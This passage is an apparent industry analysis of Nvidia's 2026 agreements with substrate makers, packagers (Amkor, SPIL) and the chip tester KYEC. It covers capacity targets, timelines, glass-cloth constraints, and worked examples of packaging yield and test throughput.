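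Samsung Electro-Mechanics can embed components such as capacitors inside a substrate, closer to the chip, which is a technical reason to buy both parts from it. The company also has a commercial reason to sell them together, since it can use a scarce substrate to help sell its capacitors. The substrates are still the main part of the agreement. The November announcements gave no MLCC volumes, and NVIDIA's release mentioned the capacitors only in a statement from the supplier's chief executive, Duck-Hyun Chang.

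### Unimicron and Kinsus in Taiwan

The companies have revealed little about Unimicron's part. Nvidia is supporting an expansion in Taiwan known as KF through a capacity reservation, which sets aside part of a factory's future output for one customer. 杨 reports that new capacity should start to become available in the second quarter of 2027 and reach full production by the middle of 2028. No multiple has been published for KF, although one has been for Ono.

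Even so, Unimicron may be the most useful of the three to Nvidia in the short run. Its first new output should come about nine months before Ibiden's. As an older supplier, it also has less to learn about what Nvidia will accept.

Kinsus Interconnect Technology, another Taiwanese substrate maker, joined the expansion in November. Under its agreement, Kinsus plans to expand the ABF substrate capacity dedicated to Nvidia "by more than 3.5x over current levels" at its Youth campus in Taoyuan. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have the additional capacity in place in the third quarter of 2028. Kinsus chief executive Scott Chen said in Nvidia's release that the two companies had worked together for more than a decade.

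If 3.5x means 3.5 times the current level, Kinsus has to roughly double its Nvidia capacity each year until then, much faster than the 36% a year in the October plan. But the multiple may be large only because Kinsus is starting from a small base. It covers only the capacity Kinsus sets aside for Nvidia, which could rise sharply while the company as a whole grew much less.

The 2.5-times target predates the Kinsus agreement, and Nvidia repeated it unchanged in November. Nvidia linked the target to the three October suppliers, so Kinsus's new capacity is probably additional, though it may be modest. Kinsus's share of Nvidia's substrates isn't public, but if it makes a tenth of them today, growing to 3.5 times that amount would add 25% to Nvidia's current supply, compared with the 150% that Nvidia wants from the October agreements.

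The new agreement suggests that Nvidia didn't think the October plan was enough, or didn't want to depend on it. A fourth supplier helps when one factory is late or has trouble with yields, provided it can make the same substrates as the others. Each supplier uses slightly different materials and settings, and Nvidia has to approve a substrate from each factory separately.

### When the new substrates arrive

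Set out by date, the plans look like this:

| Supplier and site | Planned capacity | First output | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, existing Korean lines | Not disclosed | 2026 | Significant share of yearly production for Nvidia by 2028 |
| Unimicron, KF expansion in Taiwan | Not disclosed | Second quarter of 2027 | Full production by mid-2028 |
| Kinsus, Taoyuan | More than 3.5 times current Nvidia capacity | Second half of 2027 | Additional capacity in place in the third quarter of 2028 |
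| Ibiden, Ono | 3 times current plant capacity | First quarter of 2028 | Not disclosed |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, expanded Sejong and Busan sites | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Full-scale mass production from 2029 |

Most of this supply will come too late for fiscal 2028, which ends when Ono's new lines will have barely started. Substrates also have to go through packaging, final test and assembly before Nvidia can sell the finished systems, so some of those made in late 2027 will count towards the following fiscal year. The new supply for fiscal 2028 will therefore come from Samsung Electro-Mechanics' existing lines, Unimicron's early output and perhaps, in small amounts, Kinsus.

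Nvidia raised its forecast anyway, so it must have secured most of the substrates for that year before October. By the summer, Nvidia, its rival AMD and the big cloud companies had locked in ABF substrate capacity through 2028 and were already pressing suppliers to plan more for 2029 and 2030, according to *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026).

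The October agreements are better understood as preparation for fiscal 2029 and 2030, since factories take a long time to build. Nvidia and its suppliers are therefore committing money based on expected demand two or three years away. Substrate makers want customers to pay in advance partly because they have been through gluts before.

Capacity is also unlikely to grow by a steady 36% a year. The dates in the table suggest a small increase in 2027, a large one in 2028 and another in 2029. If capacity rose by only 20% in the first year, for example, it would have to grow by about 44% in each of the next two to reach 2.5 times its starting level. A six-month delay at Ono or Sejong would do little harm to Nvidia's sales in 2027 but could easily cause the company to miss its 2029 target.

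### Glass cloth, film and machines

Substrate makers may still be short of materials even if they finish their buildings on time. According to Second Order by TKN, they see materials rather than machines as the risk to their expansion, and glass cloth is the material holding them up.

The cloth is inside the core and keeps it flat. Most materials expand when they warm up, and silicon expands very little, while copper and resin expand a lot. The packaging plant solders the chips to the substrate at well over 200°C. As the package cools, the substrate shrinks more than the silicon and the whole thing tends to bend. The difference in length is:

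**difference in length = difference in expansion rate × width × change in temperature**

If a substrate shrinks more than the silicon by 10 millionths of its length for each degree of cooling, the difference across 100 millimetres is 0.2 millimetres after 200 degrees of cooling. The contacts are a fraction of a millimetre apart, so this is enough to crack connections or pull them open. The difference is proportional to both the mismatch and the width, so larger packages need better cloth to reduce the mismatch.

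Ordinary glass fibre, used in common circuit boards, expands too much for high-end cores. These need a low-expansion glass, and Nitto Boseki, a Japanese company that started out in textiles, makes most of it. The manufacturer melts the glass, draws it through nozzles into filaments much thinner than a hair, twists them into yarn and weaves the yarn into cloth. A bubble in the melt can leave a hollow filament, and copper may later creep along it and cause a short circuit.

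Chip designers and substrate makers therefore test a new producer's cloth for months before they will use it under an expensive accelerator. An existing producer can add furnaces, but these are large and costly, so it has to decide whether the demand will last. Substrate makers, further down the supply chain, face much the same decision.

The four substrate makers will all be looking for more cloth at about the same time. If substrates also get larger and need thicker cores to stay flat, demand for the cloth will grow faster than the number of substrates. If the supply of cloth grows more slowly than the factories do, some of the new machines will stand idle.

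Nvidia's October and November lists of partners include no makers of glass cloth or ABF. Nvidia may well have unannounced arrangements with such companies, and substrate makers can use some of a prepayment to reserve materials. But if there isn't enough cloth for everyone, paying one substrate maker in advance mainly helps it outbid the others.

There is less evidence of a shortage of ABF itself. Wang reported in August that buyers had locked in ABF capacity through 2028, but this referred to the factories that build substrates with the film and doesn't show that Ajinomoto can't make enough of it. Dependence on Ajinomoto is still a weakness, because a fire or a contaminated batch there would affect Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Unimicron and Kinsus together. Having four substrate suppliers doesn't protect Nvidia against that.

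An expanded factory needs more vacuum presses, laser drills, plating lines and inspection cameras. Delivery times for these specialised machines could lengthen if every substrate maker orders at once, though so far the makers don't seem to regard this as their main difficulty. Nvidia's money can also solve this problem more directly than the others, because it lets a substrate maker order its machines early.

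Custer Consulting described the markets for substrates and for small components such as capacitors as extremely tight in the summer of 2026, with price rises of 20% to 30%. Those increases suggest that the shortage is real, but either expensive glass cloth or full factories could have caused them. The evidence that cloth is the obstacle comes mainly from one newsletter's account of what substrate makers think, and those makers have a motive for blaming their suppliers, but the claim is plausible. Prepayments can get a substrate line built in about two years, but they don't increase the supply of cloth unless someone also builds the furnaces.

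## Interposers and advanced packaging: Amkor

A packaging plant has to join the processors and memory on an interposer before it can use a substrate. Nvidia wants Amkor to expand this work in South Korea and Arizona. In November, Nvidia reached a separate agreement with SPIL for the same kind of work in Taiwan.

### Why one accelerator needs several chips

A chip-printing machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, through its mask at once. A designer who wants more circuits than fit in that area has to add a second chip. Memory has to be on separate chips anyway, because its makers use different manufacturing processes.

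The interposer has to be large enough to hold all these chips. In Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, the interposer is 3.3 times the size of a mask exposure, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA still hasn't signed with Samsung HBM*. The article also gives forecasts of 5.5 times for the Rubin generation in 2026 and eight times for 2027. Those forecasts are old and may not match what Nvidia ships, but interposers have been getting larger.

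Large interposers use up wafers quickly, since fewer fit on each wafer and more of the round edge goes to waste. For square interposers on a 30-centimetre wafer, the geometry works out roughly like this:

| Interposer size | Area | Whole interposers per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 exposures | 2,831 mm² | 16 |
| 5.5 exposures | 4,719 mm² | 9 |
| 8 exposures | 6,864 mm² | 5 |

TweakTown gives a figure of only nine H100 interposers per wafer, which looks too low for their size. Fewer fit because they are rectangular and need gaps for the saw, but that would hardly explain such a low number.

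### How a plant builds the package

A silicon interposer starts as a blank wafer. A factory etches narrow holes about a tenth of a millimetre deep, coats their walls with an insulator and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and signals between the substrate and the chips. An air bubble in the copper can block the current or make the via crack when it heats up. After filling the holes, the factory adds layers of fine wiring on top, much as it would on a chip, but without transistors.

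The next step is bumping, in which the plant grows tiny copper posts with solder tips on the chips, a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. The posts have to be almost exactly the same height, because a short one won't touch the contact opposite.

A placement machine then uses cameras to line up each processor and memory stack with marks on the interposer wafer, and sets it down within a few thousandths of a millimetre of its target position. Heat melts the solder, which joins the chip to the interposer. If a chip is slightly out of place, the solder may touch a neighbouring contact and cause a short circuit. It may also form only a partial joint, which is in one way worse because the package can pass its tests and then fail in a data centre.

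The plant runs liquid resin along the edge of each chip to protect the solder joints. The resin creeps into the narrow gap underneath, and an oven hardens it. This underfill spreads the strain of heating and cooling across the whole chip instead of concentrating it in the solder. A bubble in the resin leaves the joints around it without support.

The plant now covers the chips with moulding resin, attaches the wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds the back of the interposer until the copper vias show through. Grinding leaves the interposer only about a tenth of a millimetre thick. The plant then adds larger solder bumps to the back to connect it to the substrate. Resin shrinks more than silicon as it cools, so the wafer tends to curl, and a badly curled wafer can crack or fail to lie flat in the next machine.

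A saw cuts the wafer into units, and the plant solders each one to a substrate, adds more underfill and usually fits a metal lid or stiffening ring. The substrate and silicon expand by different amounts when heated, and the resulting warping does the most damage at this stage. The corner joints absorb the most movement because they are furthest from the centre.

Some packagers reverse the order, mounting the empty interposer on the substrate, testing it and adding the chips last. This avoids wasting the chips if an earlier step goes wrong, but the machine must then place them on a surface that may already be bent.

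### What one bad joint costs

With eight memory stacks of 2,048 data lines each, an accelerator has 16,384 lines, and each line needs one joint at the memory and another at the processor, or 32,768 joints in total. If faults are unrelated and every joint has to work, the share of good packages is:

**share of good packages = (1 − chance that a joint fails)^32,768**

If one joint in a million fails, about 97% of the packages are good, compared with only 72% if one in 100,000 fails. Real packages have many more joints, for power and control signals, but memory stacks have some spare lines that can replace faulty ones.

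Once the underfill has hardened, removing a single bad chip is rarely practical, so the plant usually scraps everything on the interposer. Suppose a packager charges $1,000 to assemble chips worth $9,000 (both figures are invented). If 5% of the packages fail, the scrapped chips average $450 per package started, nearly half the packager's fee. The contract has to specify whether the packager or the customer bears that loss.

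Scrapping a package also wastes its memory, the part Nvidia finds hardest to get. Raising a plant's packaging yield from 95% to 98% would produce about 3% more accelerators from the same supply of memory.

### Silicon, organic and bridge interposers

The process above uses a silicon interposer. Packagers can also build the wiring in thin layers of resin and copper, or place small silicon bridges only where two chips meet.

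| Type | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Very fine wiring; expands at the same rate as the chips | Expensive, brittle and hard to make very large |
| Organic | Cheaper, more flexible and easier to enlarge | Coarser wiring, so fewer connections in each layer |
| Bridge | Fine wiring where the chips need it, without one huge piece of silicon | More pieces to align and more steps that can fail |

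TSMC sells all three as versions of CoWoS, called CoWoS-S, CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L. Nvidia moved its largest accelerators to the bridge version, CoWoS-L, with Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin.

Amkor also offers more than one type. *AI智能体狂潮传导至先进封装! 英伟达加码Amkor(AMKR.US)产能，30亿美元合作打开增长空间* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界, lists 2.5D and 3D packaging with TSVs among Amkor's capabilities. In 2.5D packaging, chips sit side by side on an interposer, while in 3D packaging they are stacked. Amkor's S-SWIFT method, a form of high-density fan-out, connects chips through fine layers of wiring and belongs to the organic type.

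Amkor hasn't announced which type of interposer its Korean lines will make for Nvidia. 金融界 describes the new capacity as 2.5D/3D, and 杨 writes of interposer wafers. Together these weakly suggest silicon interposers with TSVs, since plants can also build organic and bridge interposers in wafer form. Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026) lists both high-density fan-out and 2.5D TSV among the technologies Amkor's Korean research centre works on.

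If the interposers are silicon, Amkor may buy the wafers from a foundry. Packagers often buy interposer wafers with the vias and wiring already made, then do the thinning, bumping and assembly themselves. 金融界 describes Amkor's work as wafer thinning, interconnect processing, assembly and testing, which fits this arrangement. "Interposer wafer capacity" may therefore mean the number of wafers Amkor can process, in which case a foundry would also have to make more of them.

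### Four times the capacity in South Korea

Nvidia and Amkor plan to raise interposer wafer capacity in South Korea by more than 300% by the end of 2028, which would more than quadruple it.

The capacity target is almost certainly more than four times the starting level. Companies often confuse "up by 300%" with "up to 300%", but three accounts agree that the figure here is the increase. 杨 writes that capacity is to rise by more than 300%, and EconoTimes reports that it will grow "by more than 300%". 张's *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍* uses a Chinese term that can only mean the size of the increase.

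The reports agree less on what the target covers. EconoTimes applies it to Amkor's advanced packaging capacity in general, and the summary above 张's article puts packaging growth at more than 300%. The fuller Chinese accounts limit the target to interposer wafers in South Korea. It doesn't cover all of Nvidia's packaging, most of which TSMC provides.

Quadrupling capacity between October 2026 and the end of 2028 would require growth of about 90% a year, compared with 36% a year for substrates. But neither Nvidia nor Amkor has published the starting capacity, and it may be low. If Amkor's Korean lines handled 5% of Nvidia's interposer wafers today, quadrupling that amount would raise Nvidia's total by only 15%.

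Larger interposers would also offset some of the increase. If they grew from 3.3 to 5.5 exposures over the same period, each wafer would yield nine instead of 16, so four times as many wafers would make only 2.25 times as many interposers.

Most of the construction is in Gwangju, a city in the south-west where Amkor has had a plant since the 1990s. Evertiq reports that the campus has about 152,000 square metres of manufacturing space and that Amkor already does bumping, wafer-level packaging and testing there. Amkor is also expanding in Songdo, near Seoul, where it has its global research centre.

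The Gwangju expansion started before the October agreement. In June, Amkor was considering investing about 1 trillion won there, which Korean media linked to growing orders from TSMC (Wang, 2026, *Amkor Korea weighs KRW1 trillion Gwangju expansion amid reported TSMC order growth*). By October the plan had tripled to 3 trillion won, or about $1.95 billion at the June exchange rate, for 2026 to 2031. *Amkor Triples Investment in Gwangju Chip Packaging to 3 Trillion Won* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the plan would create about 2,000 jobs, twice as many as the earlier one.

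Nvidia probably expanded or sped up an existing project, and some of the new space may serve other customers. The investment continues for about three years after Nvidia's target date, so Amkor has to install the interposer lines early in the programme.

EconoTimes dates the groundbreaking to 19 October and Evertiq to 29 October. The earlier date is more likely, since EconoTimes reported the ceremony on 20 October. Amkor has a little over two years to put up the building, install the machines and get their output approved. It hasn't announced the building's size, cost or completion date, so there is no public construction schedule to compare with the 2028 target.

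### The July agreement and the Arizona campus

Nvidia's first large packaging agreement with Amkor, on 23 July 2026, concerned the United States. Reuters' *Nvidia, Amkor strike $1.5 billion chip packaging deal* (2026) reports that Amkor's shares rose 17% in extended trading after the announcement.

Amkor's release, which the industry site 3D InCites (2026) carries in full, describes a "$1.5 Billion Multi-Year Advanced Packaging and Development Agreement" under which Nvidia will make a prepayment, but doesn't give the size of that payment. Some press accounts, including *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (Stanciuc, 2026), treat the whole $1.5 billion as a prepayment. The prepayment could be much smaller, because the $1.5 billion may also cover packaging work that Nvidia will pay for later, or the cost of developing new methods together.

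The October agreement for South Korea is worth $1.3 billion, bringing the total for the two agreements to $2.8 billion. Amkor rounds this to about $3 billion. Nvidia described it as "nearly $3 billion" in its November release and confirmed that both agreements include prepayments. The total is the value of the agreements, so not all of it should be counted as cash Nvidia has already paid.

The Arizona campus is a much bigger project than the agreement. In September, Amkor announced a second phase that would raise the planned investment to about $12 billion, because customers had already committed to more work than the first phase could handle. The first phase has 33,000 square metres of cleanroom, where the air is filtered to keep dust off the wafers, and the second would add 60,000. Amkor expects to start construction of the second phase in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029.

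In 2025, Amkor aimed to start first-phase production in early 2028. On that schedule, the Arizona site would contribute nothing to Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2028, and the second phase would come too late to help much before fiscal 2031. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how much of either phase it has reserved.

The campus will do bumping, wafer testing, assembly and final testing. TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, and without a packaging plant nearby, those chips have to be shipped to Asia for packaging before anyone can use them. The memory stacks and substrates would still come mostly from Asia.

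### SPIL's packaging lines in Taiwan

On 17 November Nvidia added an agreement with SPIL for advanced packaging in Taiwan, separate from SPIL's October plan for optical engines. Nvidia is providing what its release calls "multibillion-dollar funding", and by mid-2029 SPIL is to increase the packaging capacity it reserves for Nvidia.

SPIL's new lines will cover bumping, interposer wafer fabrication, assembly and testing, according to NVIDIA. The word "fabrication" suggests that SPIL will make interposers itself, but it's unclear whether Amkor will do so in South Korea. Keeping every step at one company avoids shipping fragile wafers between plants and makes faults easier to trace, because that company is responsible for the whole process.

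| Announced | Packager and place | Money disclosed | Planned increase | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Amkor, Arizona | $1.5 billion agreement, including a prepayment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for Nvidia's share |
| October 2026 | Amkor, South Korea | $1.3 billion agreement, including a prepayment | Interposer wafer capacity to more than 4 times its old level | End of 2028 |
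| November 2026 | SPIL, Taiwan | "Multibillion-dollar funding" | Not disclosed | Mid-2029 |

"Multibillion" normally means at least $2 billion, so Nvidia's support for SPIL could be larger than either Amkor agreement, and perhaps than both combined. SPIL may therefore be at least as important to Nvidia's packaging plans as Amkor, even though Amkor's 300% target received more attention.

The packaging dates fit the substrate plans fairly well. Amkor's Korean capacity should be ready some months after Ibiden's and Kinsus's new lines begin production, and SPIL's should follow in the year Samsung Electro-Mechanics starts full-scale production at Sejong and Busan. Nvidia's fiscal 2029 ends in January 2029, so its sales won't benefit from a full year of Amkor's expanded Korean capacity until fiscal 2030.

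### How TSMC and outside packagers divide the work

TSMC does much of Nvidia's advanced packaging in its own plants. Companies such as Amkor and SPIL provide outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT). They used to handle mostly simpler packages, while TSMC kept the most difficult work.

TSMC can split CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) into two stages. The "chip on wafer" stage, which joins processors and memory to the interposer, needs the finest alignment and puts the most expensive parts at risk. The "on substrate" stage is easier to outsource because it has larger contacts and is closer to outside packagers' traditional work. An outside packager that also takes on interposers is moving into the harder stage.

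TSMC can hire an outside packager itself. Reiser reports in *Amkor Stock Rises on Taiwan Semiconductor Partnership* that TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to buy packaging and testing services from Amkor. The two companies had already chosen technologies for Arizona, including CoWoS and InFO, according to 金融界. InFO (integrated fan-out) spreads a chip's connections through thin layers of wiring without a separate silicon interposer. TSMC's release about the Arizona partnership describes a "turnkey" service, meaning a customer can order finished packages without arranging each step.

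Nvidia can also hire the packager directly for assembly. In that case, it buys processor wafers from TSMC and memory from the memory makers and has everything sent to Amkor or SPIL. Its agreements with the two companies appear to give it this option, or at least a firm claim on their packaging lines if TSMC sends Nvidia's work there.

The overlap makes the new capacity difficult to add up, because the same line in Arizona could count as Amkor's capacity, as part of TSMC's service and as capacity reserved for Nvidia. If TSMC was already planning to send Nvidia's chips to Gwangju, the October agreement may have secured some capacity that Nvidia would have used anyway.

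Direct agreements still strengthen Nvidia's position. TSMC has to divide its packaging lines among Nvidia, AMD and other customers, while Nvidia has a contract for the capacity it has reserved at Amkor and SPIL. But Nvidia needs TSMC to make the processors that go on the interposers.

### Approving a new packaging line

After a plant's machines arrive, Nvidia has to qualify the line, checking that it can repeatedly make reliable packages, before sending its newest accelerators there. Amkor has an advantage because it already packages data-centre processors and networking chips for Nvidia, according to the July release on 3D InCites. But approval of one plant doesn't automatically extend to another, since the machines, operators and materials may differ.

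Before packaging real processors and memory, the packager tests its process on dummy chips, which have the right size and contacts but no expensive circuits. Engineers use them to adjust the temperature, pressure and flow of resin. They inspect the joints with X-rays, look for bubbles with ultrasound and cut some packages open.

The packages then go through reliability tests. In a typical test, engineers cycle them between well below freezing and more than 100°C, up to 1,000 times. At half an hour per cycle, this takes about three weeks. Other tests keep packages hot or humid for as long as 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Several tests can run at once, but if joints crack, the engineers may have to change the underfill or the solder and start again. The plant also has to make several batches in a row at an acceptable yield, because a few good samples don't prove that a line can run every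 day.

Each change of supplier can require more tests. Nvidia's expansion plans include four substrate makers, three HBM makers and three packaging companies (TSMC, Amkor and SPIL), which allows 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations for a single accelerator. Nvidia will surely approve only some of them, and it can't quickly switch to an unapproved combination when a supplier is late.

Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators roughly every year, so lines that open at the end of 2028 will probably work on those that come after Vera Rubin. Amkor and SPIL are therefore ordering machines for packages whose final size and interposer type may still change. If Nvidia moved to a much larger package or a different kind of interposer, the two companies would have to modify some of the new machines and requalify the lines.

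## Chip testing: King Yuan Electronics

Manufacturers test an accelerator's chips before packaging and test the whole package several times afterwards. Nvidia expects its total test capacity to double between 2026 and 2027, and it is paying KYEC $1.1 billion in advance to help build a new test site in the United States. KYEC, founded in 1987 and based in Hsinchu, Taiwan, calls itself the world's largest chip-testing specialist. It ranks second in testing revenue, presumably behind a packaging group that also tests chips.

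### The four tests

KYEC puts AI processors through wafer probing, final test, burn-in and system-level test, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS.

For wafer probing, the tester connects to the chip through a probe card, a board whose needles match the contacts of one chip design. Chip designers add circuits that let the tester load a pattern of ones and zeros deep inside the chip, run the chip for one step and read the result. A broken wire, or one that touches its neighbour, produces the wrong pattern. The tester also records where the fault is. Accelerators have many identical processing cores, so Nvidia can switch off a few bad ones and still sell the chip.

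It is hard to supply full power to a bare chip through needles and to remove the heat, so wafer probing tends to miss faults that appear only at full speed or high temperature. It also can't check the connections to the memory, because the packaging plant hasn't made them yet.

In the final test, a machine presses the finished package into a socket and checks whether it meets its specification. This finds damage from packaging, as well as chips that work but run too slowly or use too much power.

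Some chips pass both tests and then fail within weeks, often because a wire is slightly too narrow or a layer of insulation has a thin spot. Burn-in runs chips hot and at raised voltage so that these weak ones fail in the factory. Engineers estimate how much faster heat ages a chip with this formula:

**acceleration = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ normal temperature − 1 ÷ burn-in temperature)]**

Temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy that sets off a particular kind of failure. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip that normally runs at 70°C ages about 12 times as fast at 110°C. Ten hours of burn-in would then equal about five days of use, and more with the higher voltage.

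In system-level testing, the accelerator runs real software on a board like the one it will use in a data centre. The earlier tests check circuits with prepared patterns, which can miss some faults, such as one that appears only when the processor and all its memory are busy at once. System-level testing takes longer, but its equipment is usually simpler and can test many units in parallel.

### The cost of finding a fault late

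Wafer probing keeps Nvidia from attaching good parts to a bad processor and then having to scrap them all.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 20% of the processors on a wafer are bad, each package needs two processors, and a finished package contains $10,000 of parts and work. If wafer probing catches 95% of the bad processors, the share of bad ones among those that pass is:

**0.20 × 0.05 ÷ (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05) ≈ 1.2%**

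With two processors in each package, about 2.5% of packages would contain a bad one.

| Bad processors that wafer probing catches | Packages with a bad processor | Average loss per package built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | $3,600 |
| 95% | 2.5% | $245 |
| 99% | 0.5% | $50 |

An increase from 95% to 99% saves $195 per package. Nvidia could spend nearly $80 more on probing each processor and still save money, so longer wafer tests can be worth the cost.

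A fault that gets through all four tests costs even more. According to *京元電子到處砸錢，還要赴美設廠，到底看到多少AI訂單？* (2026), in the Taiwanese magazine 理財周刊, customers won't accept a bad chip in an AI server worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A technician has to trace the fault and swap the part, and the rest of the server may sit idle meanwhile.

### How test time limits output

The number of chips that a group of testers can handle depends on how long each test takes:

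**chips per hour = testers × share of time running × chips tested at once × 3,600 ÷ test seconds**

Suppose a plant has 1,000 testers that run 85% of the time, each testing one chip for 600 seconds. They get through 5,100 chips an hour. If the next generation of chips takes twice as long to test, the plant needs twice as many testers to keep the same output:

| Testers | Test time | Chips per hour |
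|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 seconds | 5,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 seconds | 2,550 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 seconds | 5,100 |

The formula counts every chip tested, including those that fail. It applies to each kind of test separately, so a plant can have spare final testers while packages wait for system-level test.

A plant can also test more chips with its existing machines by reducing the time they stand idle while staff change probe cards, recalibrate or wait for chips. Raising the share of time they run from 85% to 90% would add about 6% to output.

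### How much longer Nvidia's chips take to test

Several sources report that test times are rising, but none gives a time in seconds. 理財周刊 attributes the increase to larger chips that use more power and need long burn-in. 三立新聞網's *輝達大單吃不完！「這封測大廠」上半年EPS達3.91元 目標價上看370元*, a Taiwanese report on KYEC's earnings, reports a large increase in test time for Vera Rubin, along with higher test prices, and attributes KYEC's record revenue in July 2026 to Vera Rubin.

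That last claim is doubtful. 理財周刊 reported that a change to the cooling design delayed the first Rubin tests until the end of September, and that KYEC was busy with the older Blackwell chips and with processors for Amazon, Google and Meta. If so, Rubin can't explain the July record. But the delay may be exaggerated, since Nvidia took in $20 billion from Vera Rubin systems in the quarter to 25 October and must have had many of those chips tested well before then.

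赵's *英伟达“柏林GTC”对供应链的影响* summarises a report that Bank of America published the day after Nvidia's announcement. The bank's analysts think test demand is growing mainly because each chip takes much longer to test, rather than because of the number of tests.

KYEC's spending is consistent with this. Its capital expenditure was NT$13.8 billion in 2024, with NT$23.3 billion planned for 2025, according to Taipei Times (2024). For 2026 it raised its budget from NT$39.4 billion to a record NT$50 billion, or about $1.6 billion. The new budget is 3.6 times the 2024 figure, while revenue in the first eight months of 2026 was only 36% higher than a year earlier. Longer tests would explain part of the gap, but so would more expensive machines and buying ahead of expected orders.

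### Doubling capacity in a year

信報財經新聞's *輝達攜手供應鏈夥伴 未來3年基板產能提升至2.5倍* describes Nvidia's target most clearly, as doubling total test capacity from 2026 to 2027. The expansion covers sites in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore. The target is for all of Nvidia's chip testing, including work done by companies other than KYEC.

Nvidia hasn't explained whether it counts testers or the chips they can handle. If it counts testers, longer tests would use up some of the increase. Nvidia needs to deliver about 52% more product in fiscal 2028 to meet its revenue forecast after the expected price rises. With twice as many testers, it could do that as long as the average test took no more than about 32% longer:

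**2 ÷ 1.52 ≈ 1.32**

A total also doesn't show whether capacity is short for one kind of test. Bank of America expects most of the growth to be in wafer probing and system-level test, because there is already plenty of final test capacity for Vera Rubin and for Nvidia's network switch chips. KYEC's earlier purchases probably added to that capacity, since it set aside 70% of its 2025 budget for final-test machines and related tools.

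### The site in Texas

KYEC's board approved a US plant on 10 July 2026, with a spending limit of $1.4 billion. 中央社's *京元電通過美國投資設廠案 金額不超過14億美元* (2026) reports that KYEC planned to use its own funds or borrow the money. *KYEC approves US$1.4 billion US plant to expand chip testing capacity* (Wang, 2026) describes the plant as the company's largest overseas expansion, meant to help fill a gap in American packaging and testing.

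KYEC disclosed its agreement with Nvidia on 13 October, eight days before Nvidia's announcement. *輝達預付資金助美國擴產！京元電簽測試產能合作協議 同步取消3億美元背書保證* (黃, 2026) reports the terms from KYEC's filing. KYEC and its wholly owned US subsidiary, AeternZ Semiconductor Testing Corporation, signed an agreement with NVIDIA International, Inc. to build test capacity in the United States and reserve an agreed amount of it for Nvidia. KYEC will deduct Nvidia's prepayment from the testing bills, and the agreement ends once the full amount is deducted.

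The filing doesn't give the size of the prepayment, the scale of the plant or a production date. Nvidia gave the $1.1 billion figure on 21 October and said that the money would support the new facility and its equipment, and that volume production would start in April 2027.

Nvidia's $1.1 billion is nearly 80% of KYEC's $1.4 billion spending limit. KYEC owes Nvidia testing in return for the money and may spend less than the limit, so the 80% figure is not Nvidia's share of the plant's cost.

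In September, KYEC's board approved a guarantee of up to $300 million for its subsidiary AeternZ, because the customer wanted KYEC to share responsibility for AeternZ's obligations. KYEC cancelled the guarantee on the day it announced the agreement, saying a change in the contract's structure had made it unnecessary. KYEC signed the final contract alongside AeternZ, so Nvidia presumably has a direct claim on KYEC even without the guarantee.

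A summary dated 14 October in DIGITIMES's *News tagged King Yuan* says that KYEC and Nvidia were considering a site in Texas. In November, KYEC's president, Gauss Chang, said that the Texas plan was on schedule and that the US midterm elections were unlikely to disrupt it (Wang, 2026, *Semiconductor testing company KYEC keeps US AI chip testing plant on track*).

The schedule is very tight. April 2027 is nine months after the board's approval and about six after the Nvidia agreement. A test plant needs clean rooms, cooling and a large power supply, though not the chemical baths of a substrate factory. KYEC may be planning to fit out an existing building. Its engineers will also have to run the same chips through testers in Taiwan and Texas to check that the results match.

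Bank of America is cautious about the site because it expects only about 100 testers there at first. With the 600-second test and 85% running time from the earlier example, those testers could test about 4.5 million chips a year if each handled one chip at a time. With a two-hour test, they could test about 370,000.

$1.1 billion for 100 testers would be $11 million each, far more than a tester normally costs. The prepayment also supports the building and other equipment, and KYEC probably plans to add more testers later.

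### Singapore and Taiwan

Nvidia expects expanded testing in Singapore to reach volume production in February 2027, two months before the US site. Press accounts of Nvidia's announcement don't name the Singapore operator, but Bank of America treats it as KYEC.

KYEC opened a plant in Ang Mo Kio, Singapore, on 22 May 2026, at a cost of S$100 million, or a little under $80 million (KYEC, 2026). The plant can do all four kinds of test. Semicon Leaders Asia's *King Yuan Electronics Corp Invests S$100 Million in Singapore Semiconductor Testing Facility* (2026) projects that it will create more than 300 jobs. February's target is realistic for a plant already running, but Nvidia will have to share the plant with automotive and consumer electronics customers. Bank of America considers the Singapore operation fairly small and thinks it mainly suits customers who want to reduce their geopolitical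 risk.

If the US site starts with 100 testers and the Singapore plant is small, most of the doubling in 2027 will probably have to come from Taiwan. Nvidia hasn't given a date, a sum or a number of testers for Taiwan. KYEC's NT$50 billion budget suggests it is buying a lot of equipment, though not all of it is for Nvidia.

### Testers, power and staff

KYEC has to compete for machines. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most high-end testers, and by August Taiwan's packaging and testing companies were planning $14.6 billion of capital spending, according to DIGITIMES. Bank of America reports that Nvidia is increasingly placing equipment at its packaging and testing suppliers on consignment. The suppliers operate these machines without having to buy them, but the tester makers still have to build them.

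Longer and hotter tests also use more electricity. If a plant tested 1,000 accelerators at once and each drew 1.5 kilowatts, the chips alone would need 1.5 megawatts, and the cooling system would have to remove the same amount of heat. KYEC hasn't reported that a shortage of power or staff is holding back its expansion, but 理財周刊 reports that its electricity, staff and depreciation costs rose in the second quarter of 2026 as new capacity opened, which put pressure on its operating margin.

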